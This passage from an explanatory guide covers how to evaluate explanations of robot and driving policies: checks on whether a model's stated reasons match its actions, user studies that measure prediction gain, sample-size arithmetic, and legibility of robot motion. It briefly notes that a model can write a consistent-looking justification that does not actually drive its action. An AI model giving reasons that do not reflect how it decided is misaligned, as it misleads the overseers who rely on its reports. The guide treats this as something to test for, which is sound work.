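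- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

Checking the last link detects a path that fits the decision but not the reason given for it. An AI judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link. Before further training, only 27.7 per cent of one model's passages on German roads passed all five checks. Training it only to plan more accurate paths raised this to 43.4 per cent. Rewarding consistency as well raised it to 61.4 per cent but made the paths slightly less accurate.

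Foutter and colleagues prove that text which governs the action must pass these checks, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can write a consistent passage and still compute its path without using it. They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, to see whether text and path would respond together. Their model's text and path did so in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. They present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three.

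Answers to hypothetical questions need the same caution. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) asked 13 models how changes to a scene would affect a car, and also had models plan a path for the changed scene. Across models, answer accuracy did not correlate with path accuracy. Engineers should therefore check a robot's answers to "what would you do if …?" questions in simulation, where they can make the hypothetical event happen.

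Some designers try to make the text accurate by forcing the action to follow it. *Do What You Say* (2025) treats a gap between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements as a fault to correct while the robot is running. *Commit2Drive* (2026) uses the written decision to constrain the car's path, and reduces mismatches between decision and path to 1.8 per cent. A passenger who reads "slowing down" in such a car can expect it to slow down. But if the text adds that a cyclist is the reason, someone still has to test that claim by removing the cyclist from the scene and seeing whether the decision changes.

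## Testing whether people can predict the robot

An explanation can pass every accuracy check and still leave a nurse unable to predict whether the robot will slow down for the next patient. To test whether the explanation helps her, an evaluator has to ask her to predict what the robot will do and count how many predictions are correct. Few researchers do this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included any user study.

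The figure to report is the prediction gain, which is the percentage of forecasts that are correct with the explanation minus the percentage that are correct without it. If nurses with the explanation are right 63 per cent of the time and nurses without it 55 per cent, the gain is 8 percentage points.

### Running the test

Suppose the invented hospital wants to know whether a one-page decision tree helps its ward operators. The evaluator can proceed as follows:

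1. Assign nurses to two groups at random.
2. Show both groups the same clips of the robot at work, and give one group the tree as well. Allow both groups the same total time.
3. Show everyone new situations, pause each video before the robot reacts, and ask whether it will continue, slow or stop.
4. Compare each answer with the policy's action, work out the percentage correct in each group, and subtract.

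The nurses without the tree still need the clips. If they didn't watch them, the gain would include whatever the other nurses learned from watching. The test situations have to be new, or nurses could answer from memory.

Nurses also need to know that they are predicting what the robot will do, which may differ from what it should do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instructed people to guess a language model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. Without that instruction, a nurse might answer "stop" whenever she herself would stop.

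Feedback belongs in the teaching stage, because during the test it would let both groups keep learning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI's decisions in 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it. The practice trials also show why an evaluator should check an explanation's accuracy first. From the seventh trial, people's predictions were clearly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance when the explanations were fully correct, but they never clearly beat chance when the explanations were 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct. The AI was not a robot, but the result suggests that a mostly correct explanation can still help people very little in predicting behaviour.

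The mix of test situations matters as much as their number. A nurse who always answered "continue" would score 90 per cent on a random sample, like the surrogate that always predicts "continue". The evaluator should include roughly equal numbers of situations for each of the three actions, or report the score for each action separately.

The questions also need to be hard enough, since questions that everyone gets right can't show an improvement. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) proposes two measures of difficulty. The first is how much the correct answer reveals about the agent's reward function. The second is the share of a person's plausible beliefs about the agent that would lead to the correct answer. By the second measure, a question is easy if nurses might hold ten beliefs about the delivery robot and nine of them lead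 to the correct answer, "slow".

Instead of using separate groups, an evaluator can have each person forecast twice, before and after reading the explanation, as the 29 participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* did. This needs fewer people because each person's first answer serves as the comparison. But people may also improve because they have had longer to think, or because being asked again suggests that their first answer was wrong. The evaluator can measure that effect by asking for some second answers without showing an explanation in between.

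### What people should forecast

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. They describe several forecasting tasks, which this table applies to the delivery robot:

| Task | Question for the participant | Main limit |
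|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it continue, slow or stop? | Often easy to guess, and reveals little about longer behaviour |
| Next several actions | What will it do at each of the next five steps? | Early mistakes affect later answers |
| Sub-goal | Is it about to let the patient pass, or to overtake her? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Overall goal | Did its designers train it for speed, for distance from people or for low battery use? | Requires several policies with different rewards |
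| Change that would alter the action | What would have to be different for it to continue? | The smallest such change takes a lot of computation to find |

Predicting the robot's next action is the right task for the ward operator, who has ten seconds and wants to know whether the robot will stop. Predictions are harder to score when there are many possible actions. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares a game that has four possible actions with a task that has 144. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time in the game and 0.7 per cent in the larger task, where counting only exact matches would score a near miss the same as a wild guess.

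Regret, a more graded score, is the reward for what the agent does minus the reward for what the person predicted. When the delivery robot slows for the nurse in the corridor, predicting "stop" has a regret of 2.2 and predicting "continue" has a regret of 3.0. Regret depends on the designers' reward, so the evaluator still needs to count separately how often people predict a stop that doesn't happen.

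In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched 20 steps of behaviour and predicted the next five actions. If each step offers three choices, a random guesser gets all five right once in 243 attempts on average, so scoring each step makes more sense than scoring the whole sequence.

For sub-goals, evaluators may have to decide for themselves what the right answer is. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition. Starting from a state on the agent's best route, a simulated agent acts at random for a few steps and then follows its policy again. If it usually passes through the same state on its way to the goal, there is probably no good way around that state, so the state is important. A sub-goal is an important state followed by an unimportant one, and the researchers choose the threshold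 between the two. On a hospital route, the only door between two buildings would probably qualify. The definition is less useful for the delivery robot's policy, which controls only its pace, so someone would have to label sub-goals such as "let the patient pass" by hand.

Questions about the robot's overall goal and about which changes would alter its behaviour suit the engineer better than the nurse. An engineer who can say which change would make the robot continue has learned something she can test in simulation. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest timing the answers, though they warn that response times are noisy.

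### Explanations that give away the answer

The explanation "Slowing because a patient is two metres ahead" states the action, so a nurse who reads it can predict that the robot will slow without understanding the robot's behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers point out that tests of predicting the next action exclude explanations that include that action, and tests of predicting the goal exclude those that describe the goal. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem when people are asked what change would alter the action.

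A status display that shows the robot's next action may still be useful on the ward. The short status phrases in Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft study helped novices build faster. But if the screen fails, or the nurse needs to plan beyond the next step, she must rely on what she has learned about the policy. A test that lets her read the answer off the screen doesn't measure that knowledge.

One remedy is to hide the answer in the explanation. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a neural network chose what a robot would say to a group of people and whom it would address. Twenty participants watched clips, each paused just before a physical robot spoke, then read an explanation with both choices masked and had to work out what they were. The remaining words may still give strong hints. If the delivery robot's screen read "The robot will … because a patient is two metres ahead", most people would guess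 "stop" without knowing anything about the policy.

*HiBRIDGE* also asked for forecasts without an explanation, but on different clips. If those clips were harder, the explanations would seem to help even if they didn't. The evaluator can avoid this by showing each clip with an explanation to half the participants and without one to the other half.

It is safer to test people on decisions that haven't been explained to them. The nurse reads why the robot slowed in six clips, then predicts what it will do in a seventh without an explanation. The evaluator can check for remaining hints by giving a few people the explanations and questions without any pictures of the corridor. If they do almost as well as people who see the corridor, the wording is probably giving away the answers.

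### Four explanation methods in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's overall goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for every dot it ate, and the second earned points for eating energy pills and ghosts. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so it tried to lose a life quickly.

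The 100 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose one of the four goals. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, in random order, which made 400 answers per method. They also rated how easy it was to identify the goal and how well they understood the explanation, from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct | Ease | Understanding |
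|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People did better than that for all four goals only when they watched the video, and their accuracy still ranged from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for eating pills and ghosts. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People saw which parts of the screen influenced the agent but consistently associated them with the wrong goal.

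With the expected-reward explanation, participants were correct 50.5 per cent of the time for one goal, losing a life, but stayed close to chance for the other three. Only the agent trained to lose a life had negative rewards, so a participant could identify it from a minus sign without understanding anything else. This is another way an explanation can give away the answer, and an average over the four goals would hide it.

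Participants who read the sentence naming the next action also did well in one case, answering correctly 46.5 per cent of the time for the surviving agent. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, more often than any other goal. Someone who favours one answer will do well whenever it is right, so evaluators should report what people chose as well as how often they were correct.

Every group in the study received an explanation, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as a baseline, and one of the four methods was such a description. The video scored about 24 points above this baseline, the expected rewards about 6 points above it, and the saliency map about 6 points below it. Towers had developed the two methods that did best, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

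The best explanation was also the one that mostly showed behaviour. This is a problem for more elaborate methods such as the decision tree. In the hospital test, the nurses without the tree would also watch clips of the robot, so the tree would have to add something to the clips, which may already be the most effective part of the teaching.

### Saliency maps with reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did include a group without explanations. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent attacked one of four areas of a map each turn. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw saliency maps, reward bars (a chart of the reward decomposition), both or neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the attack before they saw the action and its explanation, so the explanation could not reveal that turn's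 answer.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = .005). Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the penalties it would receive for harming its allies. An engineer would value that discovery even if it didn't improve predictions of the agent's behaviour.

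The accuracy of people's forecasts depended heavily on the turn, and no group improved over time. At some turns every group did no better than random guessing, while at four others at least three-quarters of the people given neither explanation were right. At three turns, people given both explanations did worst and people given neither did best, apparently because the two together were too much to take in. Having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone, and people who had both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

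Good descriptions therefore don't guarantee good predictions. The results also make an average over all turns hard to interpret, because an explanation that helps in difficult situations and hinders in easy ones may appear to have no effect. For the delivery robot, the evaluator should decide before the test which situations, such as a patient stepping out of a side room, matter most, and report the results for those situations separately.

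Saliency maps alone have performed poorly in these tests, and their accuracy is also in doubt. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour about as well from plain screenshots as from maps that highlighted objects. Results again varied widely between trials.

### Policy summaries and teaching by demonstration

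If people learn so much from watching the robot, it matters what they see it do. A nurse who watches it roll along an empty corridor for an hour learns little about how it behaves around patients. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) cites two 2018 papers, one by Amir and Amir and the other by Huang and colleagues, that use simple rules to select the states to show. One rule selects states where the Q-values of the available actions differ widely. Another uses entropy, which is low when the policy makes one action much more probable than the others and high when it makes them about equally probable.

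Both rules can select poor examples for the delivery robot. The first, like VIPER's weights, would rank the empty corridor near the ward door above the example with the nurse. The policy may be as certain about continuing along an empty corridor as about stopping for a patient, so low entropy would not distinguish the two. An evaluator should look at the selected clips before testing them on anyone.

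Showing varied behaviour also helps. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether viewers of their video summaries could judge what agents were good and bad at, and concluded that the summaries had to cover several aspects of behaviour. A nurse who watched six clips of the same perfect stop would learn nothing about when the robot fails to stop.

Lee and colleagues use a program that keeps an estimate of the viewer's beliefs and picks clips that would correct them. They assume that people watch an agent and infer what its behaviour optimises. In their example, a robot delivers a package across a grid with patches of mud. If it makes a two-step detour to avoid mud, the viewer learns that mud is at least as bad as two extra steps. If it then drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour, the viewer learns that mud is no worse than four.

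The researchers compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each group. One group saw only demonstrations, and another also took short tests with feedback. The third group got the full method, which added more demonstrations and tests whenever they made mistakes. Everyone then predicted the agent's whole route in six new environments for each of two tasks. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full method, 43 per cent lower than with demonstrations alone. The group that got tests and feedback without the extra material did not differ significantly from either of the others.

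Most of the improvement came from the harder task, so extra teaching may be unnecessary for a simple policy. All three groups saw selected demonstrations, so the study measures the benefit of better teaching, not the gain over watching ordinary behaviour. The agents also followed the best policy for a known reward in a small grid. A neural-network policy that sometimes acts inconsistently would be harder to teach this way, because no single set of preferences would fit everything the viewer saw.

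### From games to robots

A game is a reasonable place to eliminate weak methods. Ms. Pac-Man shows the player the whole scene, most people can learn its rules in minutes, and participants can take as long as they like. If a method doesn't help people predict the agent under those conditions, it probably won't help them predict a robot in a corridor. It might still help nurses, because they know their ward better than online participants know an Atari agent and may find a highlighted patient easier to interpret than a highlighted ghost.

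The size of a gain is much less likely to carry over to other settings. The 53 per cent in Towers and colleagues' study depended on the number of goals, which was four, and on how different they were. A robot also reacts to the person watching it. If the nurse expects the robot to continue and steps aside, her movement may be what causes it to continue. Gyevnar and Towers accept simple grids as a first step but want the field to move towards settings closer to real use.

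*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings and performance data from real robot arms doing kitchen tasks. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Before each video, participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures, then rated their confidence that the robot would succeed. The researchers counted agreement that it would succeed as a prediction of success, and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure.

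Only the robot's estimated success rate on the task itself significantly improved these forecasts. With this information, people were right 61.9 per cent of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66 per cent of attempts on average, so someone who forecast success every time would have done slightly better. Counting neutral answers as forecasts of failure probably lowered the participants' score, which is a good reason to ask for the forecast directly.

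In a second part of the study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. They worried more about damage, such as a can falling on a tiled floor, but the researchers did not test their forecasts. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a physical robot arm and made a very suitable comparison between explaining what the robot had not learned properly and letting people watch it fail. However, it scored the corrections that people then demonstrated, not their forecasts. None of these studies, including *HiBRIDGE*, which used recorded clips, measured prediction gain among people standing next to a robot, so the hospital would have to run that test itself.

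### Why ratings can't replace forecasts

Asking nurses whether they understand the robot is much easier than testing them, but people's ratings of their own understanding often don't match their accuracy. In Towers and colleagues' study, people rated their understanding at 3.56 with the video and 3.50 with the sentence naming the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They found the expected rewards hardest to understand, yet their accuracy with them was the second highest.

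People's confidence in an individual answer was little better as a guide to whether it was correct. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and about 24 per cent of those were correct. With the sentence naming the next action, only 20.8 per cent of the answers people felt very confident about were correct. With the video, however, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, from 31 to 60 per cent, leaving aside five answers at the lowest confidence level.

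In other tasks, too, people's sense of understanding did not match their performance. Lee and colleagues' full teaching method reduced regret but did not change how well people felt they understood the agent (p = .41). In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, every kind of information made people feel better informed, but only one kind improved their forecasts.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* reports results from a simulated search-and-rescue game. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with explanations based on a decision path as with explanations based on examples of states and actions, but participants showed no significant preference between the two. They preferred explanations by a human expert to those based on a decision path, although the accuracy of their predictions did not differ significantly. In interviews, some participants said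 they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's behaviour because those explanations might have fitted another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably identify false statements.

Self-reports are still useful because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, however much it helps them. Evaluators can also compare people's confidence with their accuracy to find those who are confident but wrong. This is dangerous because a nurse who is confident in a wrong forecast may walk away from the robot, while an unsure nurse will keep her hand near the pause button. The evaluator should therefore collect a confidence rating with every forecast and report how often confident forecasts are wrong.

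### How many people the test needs

Suppose nurses who have only watched the robot are right 55 per cent of the time, and the hospital would consider a rise to 63 per cent worthwhile. The usual formula for the number of independent answers in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 sets the conventional 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, known as the power, of detecting a real one. The calculation is

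n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2331) / 0.0064 ≈ 590

Each nurse can answer several questions, but her answers are not independent, because a nurse who understands the robot will tend to get many of them right. If each nurse gives *m* answers, with a correlation of ρ between them, the evaluator multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For ten answers and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 1,120 answers per group, or 112 nurses.

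More questions per person help less and less:

| Answers per person | People per group, correlation 0.1 | People per group, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 590 |
| 10 | 112 | 218 |
| 20 | 86 | 198 |
| 40 | 72 | 187 |

If the correlation is 0.1, each group needs at least 59 people, however many questions they answer. The correlation is hard to guess in advance, so a small pilot is worthwhile. The evaluator should also draw the questions from a large pool. If everyone answers the same ten, the result may depend on those ten situations, and Anderson and colleagues' results suggest they could be very unrepresentative.

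Many studies are far smaller. In *HiBRIDGE*, 20 people each made two forecasts with each of two kinds of explanation, giving 40 answers per kind. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) extended Lee and colleagues' teaching method by asking some learners to explain their predictions and others to correct a wrong route as well. The study had 39 people in three groups, and 30 of them returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. No difference between the groups was significant.

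Narayan nevertheless suggests that the new methods improve memory, because average scores rose between the tests in those two groups and fell in the other. The study is too small to settle the question. With 13 people per group, ten answers each and the assumptions above, it could reliably detect a rise from 55 per cent only if scores reached about 77 per cent. The delayed test is still a good idea for the hospital, because a nurse may need the explanation a few days after reading it.

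A hospital may not have 224 nurses available. It could instead have each nurse predict the robot's behaviour before and after seeing the explanation, or look only for a larger improvement. Detecting a rise from 55 to 75 per cent takes about 85 independent answers per group, or 16 people per group giving ten answers each. With only those 32 nurses, the hospital might miss a smaller but useful gain, so a non-significant result would not show that the explanation is useless.

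### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Replacing the nurses with a language model would be far cheaper. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* partly tests this idea by having both people and GPT-4 predict the agent's next action. Both generally made their best predictions when given explanations based on a decision path. This suggests that a language model could help select promising explanations before a study with people.

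GPT-4 tended to predict that an agent in a rescue game would rescue people as soon as possible. When the agent was exploring first, and its current move fitted both strategies, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 30 per cent of cases without information about the agent's behaviour, and in 90 per cent with explanations based on a decision path. If nurses made the same forecasts correctly 55 per cent of the time without an explanation, a study with GPT-4 would greatly exaggerate how much the explanations help them.

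GPT-4 is also an old model by now. A newer one might be a worse stand-in for a nurse, because it could work out the policy from clips that leave her unsure. Matching nurses' overall accuracy would not be enough either, because the evaluator needs to know which mistakes nurses make, and a model could make different ones. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, for example, a system that represents behaviour as computer programs predicted people's next actions about as well as human observers did, but its mistakes may have differed from theirs.

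A language model is more useful for checking the test itself. Having it try to answer the question from every explanation, without seeing the corridor, would quickly reveal explanations that give away the answer. Its answers can't show what a tired nurse will understand in ten seconds.

### Making the policy itself easier to predict

If nurses still predict the robot's behaviour poorly with the best explanation, the policy may be the problem. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that designers make robots predictable on new tasks, either by having them perform much as they did on related tasks or by giving users a way to foresee their behaviour. An evaluator has to distinguish the two because changing the robot involves different trade-offs from explaining it.

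No nurse can see the 9 per cent risk of a close pass at which the delivery robot starts to slow. The engineer could instead train the robot to follow a rule that people can see, such as "slow whenever a person is within three metres". One method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot's action differs from the rule:

new reward = old reward − λ × (1 if the action breaks the rule, otherwise 0)

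Suppose the robot is three steps from the ward door and a nurse is nearby but in no danger of a close pass. Continuing is worth 14.3 and slowing 11.9. With λ set to 3, the value of continuing falls to 11.3, so the robot slows. This reduces the return by 2.4 points under the original reward, and the medicines arrive one step later. If it happens once in 30 of every 100 deliveries, the average reduction is about 0.7 points per delivery.

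The penalty can also make the robot less safe. If a nurse were so close that stopping was worth two points more than slowing, a penalty of 3 for breaking the rule would make the robot slow down instead of stopping. The engineer should allow the robot to stop without a penalty, so that the nurses' rule becomes "slow or stop". Any such change produces a new policy, so the hospital has to repeat its safety and accuracy tests.

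To separate the effects of retraining and explanation, the evaluator can test both policies with and without the explanation. The results might look like this:

| Policy | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Prediction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Retrained | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

The explanation improves nurses' predictions less for the retrained policy, although they predict that policy much better. To choose between the policies, the hospital should compare how often nurses predict each one correctly after seeing the explanation, and decide whether the improvement is worth the slower deliveries. Choosing the policy with the larger prediction gain would be a mistake, because the gain is for comparing explanations of one policy.

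## Measuring whether the robot's goal can be told from its motion

A visitor in the hospital corridor has about two seconds to tell from the delivery robot's motion which of the two doors it is heading for. For this visitor, the evaluator has to score the motion instead of an explanation.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Most work on this problem uses the distinction that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa drew in 2013 between predictable motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible motion, which reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use the example of someone making coffee. An observer who knows that he wants coffee expects him to pour beans into the grinder, while an observer who sees him pour the beans infers that he wants coffee.

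This sense of "predictable" is narrower than the criterion for explanations, which covers any forecast of the robot's behaviour, such as whether it will slow for a patient.

If the corridor had only one door, a straight path would be both predictable and legible. With two doors close together, the straight paths to them are almost the same until the last few metres, so until then the visitor can barely tell which door the robot is heading for, even if its path is perfectly predictable.

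### An observer who expects cheap paths

To put numbers on either inference, we need an observer model, which describes how people think robots move. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficiency. Every path has a cost C, such as its length, and the observer considers a path exponentially less probable the more it costs. This gives a score for predictability:

predictability = exp(−C(path))

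The most predictable path to a goal is therefore the cheapest one.

Inferring the goal takes three more steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal, given the motion so far, is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of seeing that motion if the robot had that goal.
2. The probability of seeing that motion is the share of all paths to the goal that begin with it, counting each path by its probability.
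3. The robot could finish its journey in infinitely many ways, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the total by using the cheapest one.

The result is

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

detour = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The detour is the extra cost the robot would have incurred if this were its goal. Dividing each result by the sum of the results for all goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

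Suppose the invented robot is heading for the left-hand door, and the shortest path to either door from its start is 10 units. It swings left and travels 5.6 units, which leaves it 5 units from the left door and 5.85 from the right. Its total path would therefore be 0.6 units longer than the shortest one if it went to the left door, and 1.45 units longer if it went to the right. These detours give the doors weights of exp(−0.6) = 0.55 and exp(−1.45) = 0.23, so a visitor who initially thinks both doors equally likely gives the left door a probability of 0.70. A porter who knows that most deliveries go to the left-hand ward would start with a higher probability for the left door and end up more confident.

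The probability also depends on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost would raise it from 0.70 to 0.85 for the same swing. The evaluator therefore has to fit the scale to real people's answers before using the probability to predict what visitors will think.

### The legibility score

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole motion, with more weight on early moments:

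legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | motion up to *t*) / Σ f(t)

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a weight f(t) equal to the time remaining. With four moments, the weights could be 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Moment | Weight | Direct path | Path that swings wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Legibility | | 0.56 | 0.675 |

The direct path scores (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.56. The wide path is more legible, mainly because the visitor learns more at the second and third moments. But if its cost is 10.9 units instead of 10, someone who knew the destination would consider it only exp(−0.9) = 0.41 times as probable as the direct path.

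The score has no natural pass mark. A robot whose motion revealed nothing would score 0.5 with two doors and 0.33 with three, so scores from different scenes aren't comparable. The score also depends on the weights. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) gives f(t) = t as an example of a weight that emphasises early steps, but it gives later steps more weight. With the weights reversed, the direct path would score 0.69. For the delivery robot, the evaluator could give no weight to motion after the visitor has to choose where to walk.

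Some scenes limit how clearly any motion can show the robot's goal. The closer together the goals are, the more the robot has to exaggerate its motion. If there were three doors and the robot was going to the middle one, the straight path would be the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest an outer door.

### The conflict in user studies

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether predictability and legibility also conflict for real observers. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot (a simulated "point robot"), the hand of a two-armed robot called HERB or a human hand reaching for one of two objects close together. Each character had a direct path, which scored higher for predictability, and an exaggerated one, which scored higher for legibility.

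In the legibility test, participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 and the direct paths 5.73 (p = .019), while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the human, perhaps because people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a small departure makes them hesitate.

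To measure predictability, other participants drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on average. The difference held for the dot but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa report that it also held for the human, but the p-value they print for it, 0.28, is not significant and may be a misprint.

In a follow-up to find out what went wrong with HERB, five more people described the path they expected, and each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big it would have to avoid the other object, another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object to get a grip. The observer model needs a cost function, but these people did not share one. The delivery robot has an easier task because it moves across a floor, much like the dot, but a porter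 and a first-time visitor may still expect different paths.

Both effects were small. The type of path accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, so a hospital should not expect a wide swing to make the robot's goal clear to every visitor.

### How far motion can depart from expectation

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa describe an algorithm that starts with the path that minimizes their cost function and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. They proved that with two goals and this cost function, the adjustments never end. The path becomes more and more exaggerated, bulging further from the wrong goal, and the score keeps rising.

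This happens because only the difference between the detours affects the probabilities. If a path has a detour of 5 units for the left door and 9 for the right, it makes no sense as a route to either door, but the model gives the left door a probability of 0.98. A real visitor would probably think the robot was broken.

Their remedy is an upper limit on the path's cost. They tested it with a dot moving towards one of two goals, using the lowest-cost path and six exaggerated paths with limits from 10 to 320. Each of the 297 participants in the analysis saw one path. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the lowest-cost path. The average score was highest at a limit of 40 and, contrary to their hypothesis, did not fall significantly at higher limits.

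The average does not show that, with the loosest limit, people tended either to answer almost immediately or to wait until the dot had nearly arrived. This split suggests that the middle of the path confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people each saw the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence was higher with a limit of 40 than with the most efficient path or a limit of 320. (The p-value printed for the comparison with 320 is 0.45, but the test statistic, 2.43, implies about 0.02.) People who saw the path with a limit of 320 were also much more likely to believe the dot was going to neither goal.

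The figure of 40 applies only to that scene and that cost function. The hospital would have to find its own limit by testing wider and wider swings until visitors' confidence stopped rising.

### When the observer doubts the list of goals

A cost limit keeps the robot away from paths where the observer model fails, but it doesn't correct the model's mistaken assumption that the visitor knows every goal the robot might have. She may think the robot is going to a cupboard or has malfunctioned.

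Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, add this possibility to the model as one more hypothesis, under which the robot could do anything. Every path has the same small probability under that hypothesis, so it gains ground when a path fits none of the known goals. Suppose that "something else" counts as much as a detour of 3 units:

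| Path | Detour if left | Detour if right | P(left), two doors only | P(left), with "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.6 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Extreme | 5 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The extra hypothesis barely affects the wide path, but it makes the extreme path nearly useless as a signal, without any separate limit.

It also defines explicable behaviour as behaviour that fits the observer's model of the robot. The explicability score is the total probability of every hypothesis except "something else". A robot rolling down the middle of the corridor is explicable because it could be going to either door, but it isn't legible. An inexplicable path can't be legible, because probability assigned to "something else" can't also be assigned to the true goal. Sreedharan and colleagues use "predictability" for a separate property, how well people can guess the rest of a path, so a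 robot in a side passage with only one exit is predictable even if no one knows why it is there.

They tested the link between explicability and legibility with pictures of an office robot on a grid. Participants learned that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, but that it might also have other tasks. The picture included a plant and a bin that the instructions never mentioned. One group saw a roundabout path that made it impossible for the robot to reach the mail. Under a model with only two goals, this path would prove that the robot was fetching coffee, but 27 of 30 people answered that it was doing neither. Another group saw a more natural path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal.

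The difference is far too large to be chance. The plant and the bin can't fully explain it, since most people who saw the natural path weren't misled. But no group saw the roundabout path after being told that coffee and mail were the only possibilities, so the study doesn't show how much legibility a complete list would have restored. A hospital corridor is more like the cluttered office anyway, because visitors don't have a list of the robot's possible goals.

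Two smaller experiments tested only explicability. In one, 22 people rated the same detour as slightly more surprising on a map that offered more routes close to the expected one (8.2 against 7.6 out of 10, p = .04). A wide detour may therefore look odder in an empty corridor than between parked beds, where the robot has fewer alternatives. In the other, people were about equally surprised by a path that fitted both goals and a path that fitted only one (2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale, p = .4). Sreedharan and colleagues had predicted no difference, but about 30 people per group is too few to reliably detect a modest one.

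### Testing motion on people

The evaluator can adapt these methods to passers-by:

1. Film the robot approaching each door along each candidate path, from a visitor's eye level.
2. Show each person only one path, so that earlier videos don't teach them what to look for.
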